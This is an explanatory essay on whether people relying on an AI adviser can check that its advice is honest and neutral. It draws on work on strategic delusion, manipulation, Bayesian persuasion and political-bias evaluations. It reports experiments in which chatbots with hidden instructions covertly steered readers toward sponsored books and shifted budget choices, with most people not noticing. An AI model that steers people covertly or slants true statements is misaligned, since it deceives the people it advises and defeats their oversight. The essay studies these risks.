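# Can people who rely on an AI adviser verify that its advice is honest and neutral?

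## What is the problem with advice that cannot be checked?

An AI adviser is an AI system that gives a person or organisation, called the principal, facts, forecasts, arguments or criticism and leaves the decision to them. Reliance on AI advisers is growing. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), a paper from Google, notes that AI systems tutor students, review scientific papers and carry out research, so they now produce and vet knowledge as well as look it up.

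Advice is honest if the adviser says what it believes and does not try to create false beliefs. It is neutral if its content, selection, order and framing favour no outcome except one the principal has asked it to favour. Verifying advice means establishing that it is honest and neutral without relying on the adviser's word. A principal who doubts an answer will naturally ask the adviser to justify it, and may not notice that the justification is more advice from the same source.

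A hypothetical health minister can fund one of three programmes: breast cancer screening for women aged 50 to 69, a vaccination drive before the winter, or nurse visits to families with small children, in the hope that the children will be healthier adults thirty years later. She has a week, a small staff and no medical training. She gives an AI adviser the files and asks which programme to fund. It recommends screening in four clear pages. Her staff can check the sums and look up the trials it cites, but they will have much more trouble finding the studies it left out, since they do not know which ones those are.

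### Where the question comes from

In 2018 Wei Dai, a cryptographer and long-standing writer on AI safety, argued that humans have safety problems of their own. He was challenging the assumption, made in much work on AI safety, that if an AI is aligned, meaning that it tries to do what its user wants, the user's judgement will guide it well.

Dai started from two known weaknesses of machine-learning systems. An image classifier that does well on ordinary photographs can fail badly on a picture altered very slightly to fool it (an adversarial example) or on pictures unlike those it learned from (distributional shift). Dai saw no reason to think that human judgement, especially about values, is free of similar faults, and thought that even an aligned AI could trigger them. Such an AI might change people's circumstances faster than their moral thinking could adapt. It might offer them things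 that some part of their motivation cannot resist, as games and social media already do in a milder form. When someone sincerely asked it for help with a moral question, it might produce an extremely persuasive but wrong argument.

Nobody in that last case intends harm. The AI looks for considerations the person will find compelling, and people find some false claims compelling.

How bad this is depends on how one reads the analogy. On a mild reading, people have a few bugs that show up in rare situations. Dai meant something stronger: human judgement may be sensible only within a small and ill-defined region of situations, with bad behaviour all around it. Other researchers objected that people also reason slowly and explicitly, and can notice when a gut reaction has gone astray. Dai granted that intuition and reflection check each other, and that this protects people against most human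 persuaders. But the two can err together, as they do when someone reasons towards a conclusion they already want, and Dai doubted that the arrangement would survive a much more capable persuader. All of this was argument by analogy, with no experiment behind it. (Dai also discussed AI systems that manipulate people on purpose, and thought attack easier than defence there.)

### Helping with beliefs only

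One reply is that AI should stay away from people's values altogether and improve only their epistemics, meaning how they form beliefs and weigh evidence. The adviser would work out what each programme is likely to achieve, and the minister would decide what matters.

Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) makes the case for this kind of help. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how society might handle the arrival of very capable AI, and the essay's author thinks most of the gravest risks come from "unforced errors". For example, hardly anyone in power wants AI systems to seize control, but many may underestimate the danger. If people held well-calibrated beliefs about it, the author's own probability of such a takeover would more than halve. The essay suggests AI could also improve ethical reasoning by helping people picture the realistic consequences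 of a moral principle, forecast which ways of deliberating will go wrong, and identify the factual disagreements beneath a moral one.

Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, states a similar hope as two conditions: people turn to AI systems as trusted advisers, and the trust is well placed because those systems consistently use reliable methods to find out what is true. *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, a forum version of the same essay, suggests that good advisers might recognise the danger of a runaway in which AI systems build ever better AI systems, and advise against it. It also observes that powerful AI advisers already shape decisions across society. The first condition is therefore well on its way to being met, whether or not the trust is well placed.

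As an answer to Dai, the reply is weaker than it looks. A persuasive moral argument is itself a piece of help with reasoning, so a rule that confines AI to helping with reasoning does not keep it out. There is also an objection that applies even when the question is purely factual:

1. Help with beliefs is worth most where the principal knows least.
2. Where the principal knows least, the principal cannot check the help.
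3. So where the help is worth most, the principal must trust the adviser on the very point at issue.

The first premise is a tendency with many exceptions. For example, an experienced statistician can save most of a day by using a system that does the work in a minute, and she can still spot its mistakes. But the minister wants something she could not have produced herself however long she had, and the reply to Dai depends on this kind of help to prevent large errors.

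The conclusion follows only if the principal has nothing to go on except her own knowledge and the advice. She may also be able to look at how the adviser's earlier recommendations turned out, have a second AI system criticise the first, or rely on an outside body that has tested the model. Each of these shifts some of her trust from the adviser to another source, which helps only if that source is easier to verify.

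I expect most readers to doubt the second premise, and with reason, because checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. How often this is true depends on the subject and on the kind of failure she is checking for.

### False, slanted, or corrosive

The simplest failure is a false statement, such as when the adviser cites a trial that nobody ran or gets the number of deaths wrong. People can catch it by checking the statement against the facts, and a single clear mismatch is enough to show that it is false. The minister's staff can do this for any claim whose source they can find and read.

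Advice can also favor one option even when every statement in it is true. Medical statistics are a well-studied example. According to *Chances and risks in medical risk communication*, 4 in 200 healthy women aged 50 to 69 will die of breast cancer within twenty years without screening, and 3 in 200 will if all of them attend screening. An adviser can truthfully call this a 25% reduction in deaths, since screening saves one of the four, or a reduction of half a percentage point, since it saves one woman in 200.

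Suppose, with invented figures, that the vaccination drive would cut a person's risk of a hospital stay from 2% to 1%, a reduction of 50%, or one percentage point. An adviser that favours screening writes "25% fewer deaths" next to "one percentage point off the risk of a hospital stay". An adviser that favours vaccination writes "half of all hospital stays" next to "half a percentage point off the risk of death". The figures in both briefings are correct, but the briefings push the minister in opposite directions.

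The choice of figure affects how people judge a treatment. *Development and Piloting of a Web-Based Tool* reports that both laypeople and health professionals perceive a treatment effect as larger and more convincing in relative form (the 25%) than in absolute form (the half point), so a medical degree would not fully protect the minister. Systematic reviews cited in *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction* found that the relative form also makes people more likely to decide in favour of treatment. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* adds that health information more often comes in the relative form, so an adviser could pick up the habit from ordinary sources without anyone intending a slant.

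The minister can counter this slant by insisting on seeing the risk with and without each programme, a format that gave people more accurate perceptions in the same reviews. But she can ask for it only because researchers have already identified the slant. No list covers every way an adviser could slant its advice by choosing which studies to mention, which harms to count or which programme to describe first.

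A fact-checker can therefore confirm every sentence of the briefing without learning whether it is slanted. Detecting a slant requires comparing many answers. In a counterfactual test, evaluators ask the same question many times with one irrelevant detail changed, such as the party in government, and see whether the recommendation shifts. Forethought proposes several related tests. Evaluators could look for contradictions between what an AI tells different audiences, or for changes in tone, evasiveness or sources when a question touches a subject in which the AI or its developer has a stake. They could also test whether people answer questions about a topic better or worse after discussing related topics with the AI. If people do systematically worse, the AI may be misleading them, even if nobody can identify which sentence misled them. A minister with one question and one week could not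 run most of these tests.

The remaining failure is a gradual loss of the ability to check. Suppose the ministry uses the adviser for five years and it serves them well. The staff stop reading trials, the people who could read them leave, and nobody hires replacements. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* lists this risk as "epistemic dependency". Inspecting the advice will not reveal the loss, because the advice may be faultless. The ministry could detect it by testing how well staff judge a briefing without the adviser, once now and once in a few years. The loss also matters for the other two failures, because staff who can no longer read a trial cannot catch a false claim about one.

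### Which advice is easy to check

A competent reader or a proof-checking program can go through a mathematical proof line by line, even if the proof took years to find. A user can run a computer program and see whether it does the job, at least on the cases someone thinks to try. Anyone can check a forecast of next month's vaccine uptake by waiting a month. In cases like these the second premise of the objection fails, because a principal who knows very little can still find out whether the adviser was right.

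Advice on long-run policy and contested ethics is much harder to check, for the developer as well as the principal. Getting a model to report the information it has when humans cannot check the answer is a research problem known as eliciting latent knowledge. Training also needs some signal of what a good answer is. Forethought attributes part of the success of AI coding systems to the ready supply of such signals, and contrasts this with conceptual work, where it is hard to say what makes a clarification "actually clarifying, rather than just satisfying". Where no better signal exists, developers fall back on human judgement, and a process that rewards answers people find helpful can end up rewarding persuasiveness. Even without a hostile AI or a dishonest company, the result can be what Forethought calls "epistemic misalignment", in which powerful tools steer people's thinking away from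 the truth in ways that people fail to detect.

Forecasts become harder to check the further ahead they reach. In its 2024 essay, Forethought imagined AI forecasters at three ranges. For tomorrow's news, they would have almost unlimited practice, since AI systems could write the questions, answer them and score the answers a day later. Between one and twelve months ahead, there would be less data, but still enough to learn which styles of reasoning do well. Beyond a year, there would be no outcomes to train on, so developers would have to rely on human feedback and any lessons that carry over from the shorter ranges. The nurse visits, which pay off in thirty years, fall in this last range.

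A thirty-year forecast can at least be checked eventually, whereas advice on contested ethical questions may never be. In a 2026 podcast, Forethought discussed whether people could tell that an AI was superhuman at philosophy, given how hard it is to evaluate philosophy beyond one's own competence. Dai has since argued, in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, that defending against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, which means working out what philosophy is and what counts as progress in it, and that this could take at least several decades.

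People who share this worry disagree about what standard a solution must meet. In the comments on *AI for AI for Epistemics*, one reader wanted "high justified confidence" that the problem has a solution, and feared that heads of AI companies would mistake partial measures for sufficient ones. A co-author replied that they aim to help on the margin, and accept that a good outcome would also depend partly on luck. The co-author also doubted that solving metaphilosophy would be enough, because people might not care to do philosophy well even if they knew how.

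The minister's choice depends on four judgements that span this range. She will know within weeks whether the adviser was right about vaccine uptake. Her staff, or a statistician she trusts, can check the screening figures against published trials. Nobody can yet check the claim about the children, and no trial will settle how to weigh a death at sixty against a healthier start in life. An adviser could be right about the uptake and the trials and still change which programme comes first with a modest slant on the other two.

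## What would make advice honest, and what would make it neutral?

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) call an AI system truthful if it states only what is true, and honest if it states only what it believes. Anyone who can find the facts can check whether a statement is true, but checking whether it is honest requires knowing what the system believes. For many systems, it is unclear whether they have beliefs at all.

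Suppose the adviser tells the health minister that screening will save one woman in 200. If it learned this from a trial with a hidden error, the statement may be honest but false. The statement would be dishonest, even if the figure happened to be right, if the adviser's own best estimate was that screening saves nobody and it gave the figure readers expect instead.

What connects the two is a property that Evans and colleagues call being undeluded. For any statement S:

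- Honest: if the system states S, it believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.
- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.

A system that is honest and undeluded is therefore truthful, but an honest system can still say false things if its beliefs are false. Evans and colleagues think this leaves a loophole, which they call strategic delusion. If training rewards a system both for sincerity and for stating some convenient falsehood, the easiest way to earn both rewards is to believe the falsehood, and the system would then pass any test of honesty.

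Evans and colleagues would rather hold AI systems to a standard of truthfulness, which requires them to avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system of the day should have been able to tell. Applying this standard doesn't require knowing what the system believes. It deliberately doesn't cover why the system made a statement, how the listener took it, or what the system left out, and a system that says nothing meets it. Evans and colleagues also want AI not to mislead people with true statements, among other things, but they leave that out of the standard because it is too vague to enforce. Unfortunately, the enforceable part is roughly what the minister's staff could already check.

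They also want AI systems to be calibrated. An adviser is calibrated if the things it calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. A single forecast can't show whether an adviser is calibrated. A calibrated adviser may also still be uninformative. If seven winters in ten bring a flu outbreak, an adviser that says "70%" every autumn is calibrated, but it doesn't help the minister tell whether this winter is more or less risky than usual.

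An adviser can be neutral without being honest, for example by inventing equally flattering figures for all three programmes. It can also recommend screening and still be neutral, if the evidence and the minister's own aims support that choice.

### Manipulation without a manipulator

The kind of honesty the minister needs also rules out trying to mislead with true statements. "Trying" suggests an intention, and it is doubtful whether an AI adviser has intentions. Philosophers who study manipulation between people have faced a similar problem, and their accounts differ on how much of a mind a manipulator must have.

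The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three groups. On some accounts, manipulation bypasses the target's reason, for instance because it is hidden. An adviser that always lists screening first could meet the hiddenness condition without intending anything, as long as the minister never notices that the order has influenced her. One problem with this account is that nagging and guilt trips are plainly manipulative but not hidden.

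Other accounts define manipulation as tricking someone into a false belief, an inappropriate emotion or a misplaced focus of attention. In Claudia Mills's version, the manipulator offers bad reasons disguised as good ones and knows they are bad, so a system without beliefs could not manipulate anyone. A machine more easily counts as manipulative under versions that require only that the resulting belief or emotion be faulty.

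Accounts based on pressure cover nagging and emotional blackmail. A chatbot could produce such messages whatever was going on inside it, but the minister would probably notice them.

The philosopher Michael Klenk's account of manipulation suits AI best. In *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), he defines manipulation as influence that aims at some effect by a method that was not chosen in order to show people their reasons. The aim can be a function rather than an intention. A website that makes subscriptions hard to cancel has the function of keeping customers, even if no designer planned it. A video recommender that selects whatever keeps people watching does so regardless of whether they have any reason to watch.

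On this view, people can manipulate others even with good arguments. Klenk discusses a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because she thinks the arguments will win her the election. If she thought something else would work better, she would use that instead.

The same reasoning applies to an adviser. If developers rewarded briefings that readers found convincing, and nobody rewarded good reasons for their own sake, the adviser's methods are indifferent in Klenk's sense. If they rewarded sound reasoning, the methods are not wholly indifferent. Two advisers could therefore write identical briefings while only one of them manipulated the minister, and she could not tell which without learning how each came to write that way. The account may also be too broad. Klenk says it is still a challenge to avoid classifying generative AI systems in general as manipulative.

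Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, take a more practical approach and separate incentives, intent, covertness and harm, which definitions of manipulation tend to mix. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would raise its reward in training, though it may never learn to act on that incentive. It has intent, in their sense, if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective. This definition requires no claim about consciousness, and it suggests an experiment in which researchers change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts to keep its influence.

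The minister, who suspects that the adviser favours screening, could try a crude version by demanding absolute risks throughout. If the slant disappears, the adviser was probably repeating a habit from its sources. If the adviser gives absolute risks in the next briefing but now dwells on the vaccine's side effects, that looks more like planning, although one change could easily be chance.

### How a truthful report can steer

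In the screening example, the choice between relative and absolute risks sways people because of a weakness in how they read percentages. But Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed in *Bayesian Persuasion* that even a perfectly rational reader who is told only the truth can be steered.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's "Bayesian Persuasion" gives the example of a prosecutor and a judge who both start from a 30% probability that the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and convicts if the probability reaches 50%, while the prosecutor wants a conviction regardless. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, including whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order. The law requires him to report the full result, and the judge knows exactly which investigation he chose.

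With no investigation the judge always acquits. With a perfect one she convicts the guilty 30%. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and also for some share x of the innocent. By Bayes's rule, the judge's belief in guilt after such a result is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x).

This probability is at least 0.5 as long as 0.7x is no more than 0.3, so x can be as high as 3/7. The prosecutor chooses 3/7 because a smaller x would produce fewer convictions, while a larger x would leave the judge less than 50% sure of guilt, and she would acquit everyone. (The model assumes that she convicts at exactly 50%. If she wouldn't, the prosecutor can set x slightly lower.) With x at 3/7, the result points to guilt with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6.

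Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. The investigation implicates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the innocent ones, and the judge convicts 60 people, half of them wrongly.

The prosecutor has not lied or hidden any results. The judge's beliefs are also calibrated. She thinks each of the 60 defendants is as likely to be guilty as not, and half of them are guilty. She is certain that the other 40 are innocent, and they are. Her beliefs average 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, the same as her initial belief, which is all Bayes's rule requires. Yet only the prosecutor has benefited from the investigation, because the judge reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, the same number as if she had acquitted everybody without reading a report.

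The minister could be in the same position as the judge. Suppose she gives the nurse visits a 30% chance of improving children's health and will fund them if that chance reaches 50%. The adviser favours the visits and chooses the analysis. It could look at children's medical records or at whether parents say they feel more confident after a year. Suppose parents say this wherever the visits improve health, and also in 3/7 of the places where the visits do nothing for health. The adviser picks parental confidence, explains the choice and reports the result in full, so the slant lies entirely in what it chose to measure. With these invented numbers, the minister funds the visits 60% of the time.

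Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the receiver sees how the sender designed the test. Medicine comes close, since major journals require researchers to register a trial's design before enrolling patients. A minister reading an AI briefing often has no such record, so she doesn't know which analyses the adviser considered, or whether it would have reported the medical records if they had looked better.

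Her decision then depends on how much she trusts the adviser. Suppose she assumes the adviser chose a good analysis, with a false-positive rate of one in ten. A favourable result would raise her belief from 30% to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.07), or about 81%. But if the adviser had picked an analysis that comes out favourable whatever the facts, she would fund the visits every time and be right 30% of the time.

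Suppose instead that she is wary. She reasons that an adviser with this leaning would pick such an analysis, so she learns nothing from a favourable result and never funds the visits. Even an adviser with excellent evidence could not convince her. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other arrangement for communicating gives the adviser more than theirs does. Their proof assumes that the minister draws the right conclusions from what she sees and doesn't see, so the 60% limit holds if she is wary but doesn't protect her if she is trusting.

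*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models a case in between, in which a central bank's official report is sometimes replaced by a message the political leader chooses, and the firm that reads it cannot tell which it has received. If the minister receives a perfect analysis that someone may have replaced with a favourable one, the chance of replacement is the false-positive rate. With her numbers, if she thinks that chance is above 3/7, a favourable report will not persuade her to fund the visits, even if it is the original analysis.

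All of this assumes that the adviser prefers one outcome and that the principal's choice changes at a threshold. An AI system may have no preferred outcome, but if training has taught it to pick the measures that make a programme look good, the same calculation applies to the minister's decision.

### How developers measure neutrality

Two leading developers published tests of political neutrality in late 2025. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), published in October by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used about 500 questions. There were five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranged from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. An OpenAI model, GPT-5 thinking, graded each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1. It checked whether the answer had any of five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, offering political opinions as the answering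 model's own, covering only one side, and refusing to answer without good reason.

The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored up to 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Bias was slight on neutral questions and moderate on charged ones, and charged liberal questions pulled the models further than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. It says this figure is low partly because most people aren't asking ChatGPT about politics, which makes the figure less reassuring. The test left out web search, so it didn't check how the models choose sources, which is what the minister would most want checked. OpenAI promised further improvements in the post, which gives no later scores.

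Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) a month later. In its counterfactual test, evaluators make the same request on behalf of opposite sides, for example for Democratic and for Republican healthcare policy, and compare the two answers. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score for even-handedness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers to 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics.

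Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic treats the top four as roughly equal. It also measured how often answers acknowledged opposing views. Opus 4.1 had the highest rate, at 46%. Sonnet 4.5's rate was 35%, which Anthropic corrected from 28% on 24 November.

A model can score 94% for even-handedness while most of its answers leave out the other side, because it does so equally for both sides. The score compares the model's answers to a pair of opposite questions, but the minister sees only one of those answers unless she asks both questions. Even a perfectly even-handed model, in this sense, can therefore give her a one-sided briefing.

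Scores for even-handedness also depend on the grader. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of individual judgements, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed on only 85%. The agreement between models is somewhat reassuring, though both could share a political lean. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite and balanced but did not do what the user had asked, while Sonnet 4.5 failed such pairs. The two graders differed most on Llama 4, so its low score depends partly on how the grader interpreted the instructions.

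### Neutral compared with what?

Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias or agreed way to measure it. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that full neutrality cannot exist. They say the midpoint between left and right isn't neutral, because moderation is also a political position. Silence isn't neutral either, since doing nothing favours whichever side is already stronger. The ideal of neutrality rests on values such as tolerance, which not everyone shares. They also argue that nobody could confirm that a system was neutral, because consequences are uncertain and intentions are hidden.

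They also make the technical argument that people with views of their own produce the training data and the ratings, and that a model that is neutral on average may still favor one side in a particular answer. I find this the weaker part, since it shows that neutrality is hard to build but not that it is impossible.

Fisher and colleagues reply by drawing on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that neutrality can be a matter of degree. They describe eight ways to approximate it, each with a drawback. For example, a model can refuse political questions, which is fair but unhelpful. It can present every reasonable view, but then someone must decide which views are reasonable, and weak claims may seem more credible beside strong ones. It can label its own bias, although people who know about a bias may still be swayed by it. A market of models with different leanings might balance out, provided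 that users know what those leanings are.

Some of the eight kinds of neutrality conflict. Under uniform neutrality, a model gives the same answer whoever is asking. Under reflective neutrality, its answers match the user's outlook. An adviser cannot do both on a question where the minister and her opponents disagree.

Much of this dispute doesn't matter to the minister. She wants an adviser that does not push an outcome she hasn't asked it to push, and it need not stand equally far from every party. But some of the difficulty remains. If the adviser declines to recommend anything, the programme that already has a budget will probably keep it. If it lists three programmes, it has to put one first, and the order may influence her choice.

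Choosing a frame on purpose can be manipulative, even when some framing is unavoidable. Some defenders of nudges (small changes in how a choice is presented, meant to improve what people choose) conclude that it cannot be, because every choice has to be framed somehow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a good counterexample. Passengers on a packed subway car cannot avoid bumping into each other, but that does not entitle one of them to shove a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. Similarly, an adviser has to put some programme first, but it can shuffle the order instead of picking the one that steers people's choices.

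Calling an order or an emphasis slanted, though, requires a standard to compare it with, and somebody has to choose that standard. OpenAI compares answers with the Model Spec, its own document on how its models should behave, and even the example answers it wrote to illustrate the standard did not score zero for bias. Anthropic compares the answer to a request with the answer to the opposite request, which assumes that both requests deserve equal treatment. Politics is also relevant to these choices. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic publicised its neutrality as the Trump administration was stepping up a campaign against "woke AI".

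Fisher and colleagues also had to choose targets when they tested several models, and they call those targets subjective. They decided that questions about universal human rights don't require several viewpoints. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several viewpoints on 68.8% of those questions and so missed the target. A researcher who thought every contested question deserved several viewpoints would have given it credit for the same answers.

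Measures of manipulation have the same difficulty. One could compare a person's beliefs before and after the advice, but Carroll and colleagues point out that this treats every change of mind as harm, including changes caused by good news reporting. One could estimate how her beliefs would have changed without the system, but nobody can observe that. Klenk suggests comparing the adviser's method with the one it would have chosen if it aimed to reveal reasons, but someone would have to work out which method that is.

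The minister can at least set her own baseline before she reads the advice, by writing down which outcomes count, over how many years, and which details should not affect the recommendation. Choosing those details takes judgement. The party in government doesn't affect how well screening detects cancer, so a recommendation that shifts with the party looks slanted. But the party may have a large effect on whether nurse visits are still funded in ten years, and that could be a legitimate reason for the recommendation to change.

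## Do people notice when an AI adviser steers them?

The minister's baseline protects her only if she compares the advice with it, and she is most likely to do that when the advice seems odd to her. Several research groups have studied how well people do without such a baseline. They give a model a hidden goal, let people take its advice, and measure how much people's choices or opinions change. Some groups also ask people afterwards whether they noticed anything.

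### Selling a book

The most detailed test of whether people notice steering involved shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495, and told them they would receive it. The software secretly picked a random fifth of the books each reader saw to be "sponsored", so readers unaffected by the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

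There were five groups. One used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top. The other four talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models of the time, among them GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5:

- In the placement group, the chatbot showed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally.
- In the persuasion group, the model had instructions to talk readers into the sponsored books.
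- In the labelled group, it had the same goal, but readers got a warning beforehand and saw the word "Sponsored" beside each promoted book.
- In the concealed group, it had instructions to persuade readers without letting them notice.

| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Accuracy of those who noticed | Detection accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
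| Chat, placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Chat, persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Chat, labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Chat, concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot did little by itself to change the share of people who chose a sponsored book. Telling the chatbot to persuade people nearly tripled that share, and the five models did not differ significantly in how persuasive they were.

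The last column of the table is based on what readers reported after choosing. They first said whether they had perceived any bias or promotional steering. Those who said yes then named the books they thought the system had favoured, and their score was the share of those books that were sponsored. Anyone who said no scored zero. The scoring is generous in one respect, since a reader who named one sponsored book and missed three others would score 100%.

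In the persuasion group, only 22.3% of people reported any bias, and the books they named were sponsored 80.1% of the time. Multiplying the two gives the 17.9% average. Most people who missed the chatbot's steering therefore suspected nothing, rather than suspecting bias and naming the wrong book.

Even if everyone who noticed the bias had also chosen a sponsored book, 39 in every 100 readers in the persuasion group would have chosen one without reporting any bias. (Chance could account for up to 20 of them.)

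These figures give a rough idea of how much the minister can learn from her own impression. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that her adviser is covertly arguing for one programme, and that she is as perceptive as these readers. The chat placement group, in which 89.3% reported no bias, can stand in for people whose adviser isn't arguing for anything. In the concealed group, 85.4% reported none. If she notices no bias, the probability that her adviser is steering her falls from 50% to 0.854 / (0.854 + 0.893), or about 49%. If any steering would be as blatant as in the persuasion group, it falls to 47%. She would learn more from noticing bias, which would raise the probability to 58% for steering like the concealed group's and 68% for steering like the persuasion group's.

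The readers' confidence was also a poor sign of whether they had been steered. They rated how sure they were that the book suited them, and the persuasion group averaged 3.8 out of 5 and the search group 3.9, which was not a statistically significant difference.

### What the chatbot did to persuade them

Salvi and colleagues also analysed how the models described the books. In the persuasion group, the models used superlatives and emotional language for nearly all the sponsored books and hardly any of the others. They often tied a sponsored book to the reader's stated tastes, or added plausible praise that nobody could verify from the catalogue. Demonstrably false praise, such as an invented award, was rare, and only 3 percentage points more common for sponsored books than for the rest.

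The models also played down the other books by attaching caveats to them or describing them in a flat line or two. These two tactics predicted whether a reader chose a sponsored book better than any form of praise did, though this is only a correlation, since the models chose when to use each tactic. A briefing could treat the minister's vaccination drive the same way, giving it a short, accurate paragraph with two reasonable caveats, and her staff would find nothing to correct.

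Compared with chat placement, persuasion raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 34 percentage points, but concealed persuasion raised it by only 14. Models in the concealed group described the other books more fully and tailored their pitch to the reader less. So the risk of being noticed limits what a covert persuader can achieve, at least in one conversation. A persuader that advises the same person on many decisions could use just a small push on each.

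### What labels and debriefing changed

Labels are the standard remedy for hidden advertising. Here the labels and the warning together reduced the share of readers choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, from 61.2% to 55.5%. The difference was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval, which runs from a reduction of 15 points to an increase of 4, doesn't rule out a useful effect. Even a reduction of 15 points would have left 46% of readers choosing a sponsored book, more than twice the rate expected by chance. The comparison is also a little less secure because the two groups took part in separate studies about three weeks apart.

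Only 39.9% of the labelled group reported any bias, even though the experimenters had told all of them about the promotion. Salvi and colleagues suggest that readers took the label as a fact about the book and did not connect it with the chatbot's arguments. Some may also have felt that disclosed promotion isn't bias. If so, the 35.1% understates how many of them knew the chatbot was steering them. This explanation fits their choices less well, since most of the group still chose a sponsored book. The model sometimes presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

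At the end, participants could keep their book or swap it for one dollar. They then learned the experiment's purpose and which books had been sponsored, and could decide again. In the persuasion group, the share keeping the book fell from 37.6% to 32.4%. Of the roughly 150 people who had kept it, 26 now took the dollar, while 5 people who had taken the dollar now kept the book. The share also fell by about 5 points in the labelled and concealed groups, by 3 in the chat placement group, and by 1 in the search group, though this last drop was not statistically significant.

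Readers in the labelled group already knew which books were sponsored, so their drop after the debriefing must reflect something they had not learned from the labels, presumably that the chatbot had been trying to influence them. The minister cannot debrief herself, because a debriefing has to come from someone who already knows what the adviser was trying to do.

Salvi and colleagues take the small size of these drops, and the fact that persuaded readers kept their books as often as anyone else, as evidence that the models genuinely convinced people. But readers may instead have cared too little about the choice to revise it. In every group most people preferred a dollar to the book, and in a pilot nearly everyone preferred two dollars.

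### Splitting a budget

An experiment on political advice comes closer to the minister's job. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 299 Americans, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans. (Fisher also led the paper on political neutrality discussed above.) Participants played a mayor dividing leftover money among public safety, schools, welfare and services for veterans. They proposed a split, discussed it with a chatbot, and made a final decision. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, a much older model, with hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral.

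Both parties moved towards the chatbot's side. After talking to the conservative chatbot, Democrats cut schools' share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and welfare's by 2.7, and gave 5.5 points more to veterans and 3.0 more to public safety. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot gave 5.0 points more to schools and 3.4 more to welfare, mostly by cutting public safety by 6.6.

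In a second task, participants used the chatbot to learn about an obscure political topic, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. Their opinions generally moved towards the chatbot's side. However, the liberal chatbot did not raise support for liberal causes more than the neutral one did, because the neutral one also raised support among participants from both parties.

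Afterwards, participants said whether the models had seemed "biased in any way". In the biased groups, 54% answered that they likely or definitely had. This is much higher than in the book experiment, but the two figures aren't really comparable, because people may expect political bias more readily than a sales pitch and the question covered any kind of bias. Fisher and colleagues also looked only at how often people missed the bias, so the 54% may include people who would have called any chatbot biased.

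More worryingly, people who noticed the bias moved about as far as those who didn't. Fisher and colleagues warn that the sample may have been too small to reveal a difference. They also couldn't randomly assign who noticed, and people may have become suspicious because the chatbot was pushing them hard. Still, there was no sign that suspicion protected anyone. This could be because it is hard to know how much to correct for the bias. A mayor who senses that the chatbot favours the police doesn't know how much she would have given them without talking to it.

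The conservative and liberal chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques but emphasized different considerations. The conservative one focused on citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal one stressed fairness and economic opportunity. These are all legitimate considerations, and a fact-checker would not object to them.

The study did not include a group that received a warning. Participants learned about the bias after the last task, when they could no longer change their budgets.

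### Finishing people's sentences

An AI system can also influence people who haven't asked it for advice. Suppose the minister's staff write their own memo, using a writing assistant that suggests how to finish each sentence. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment in which 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant set up to argue one side, and this affected both what they wrote and the views they reported in a survey afterwards.

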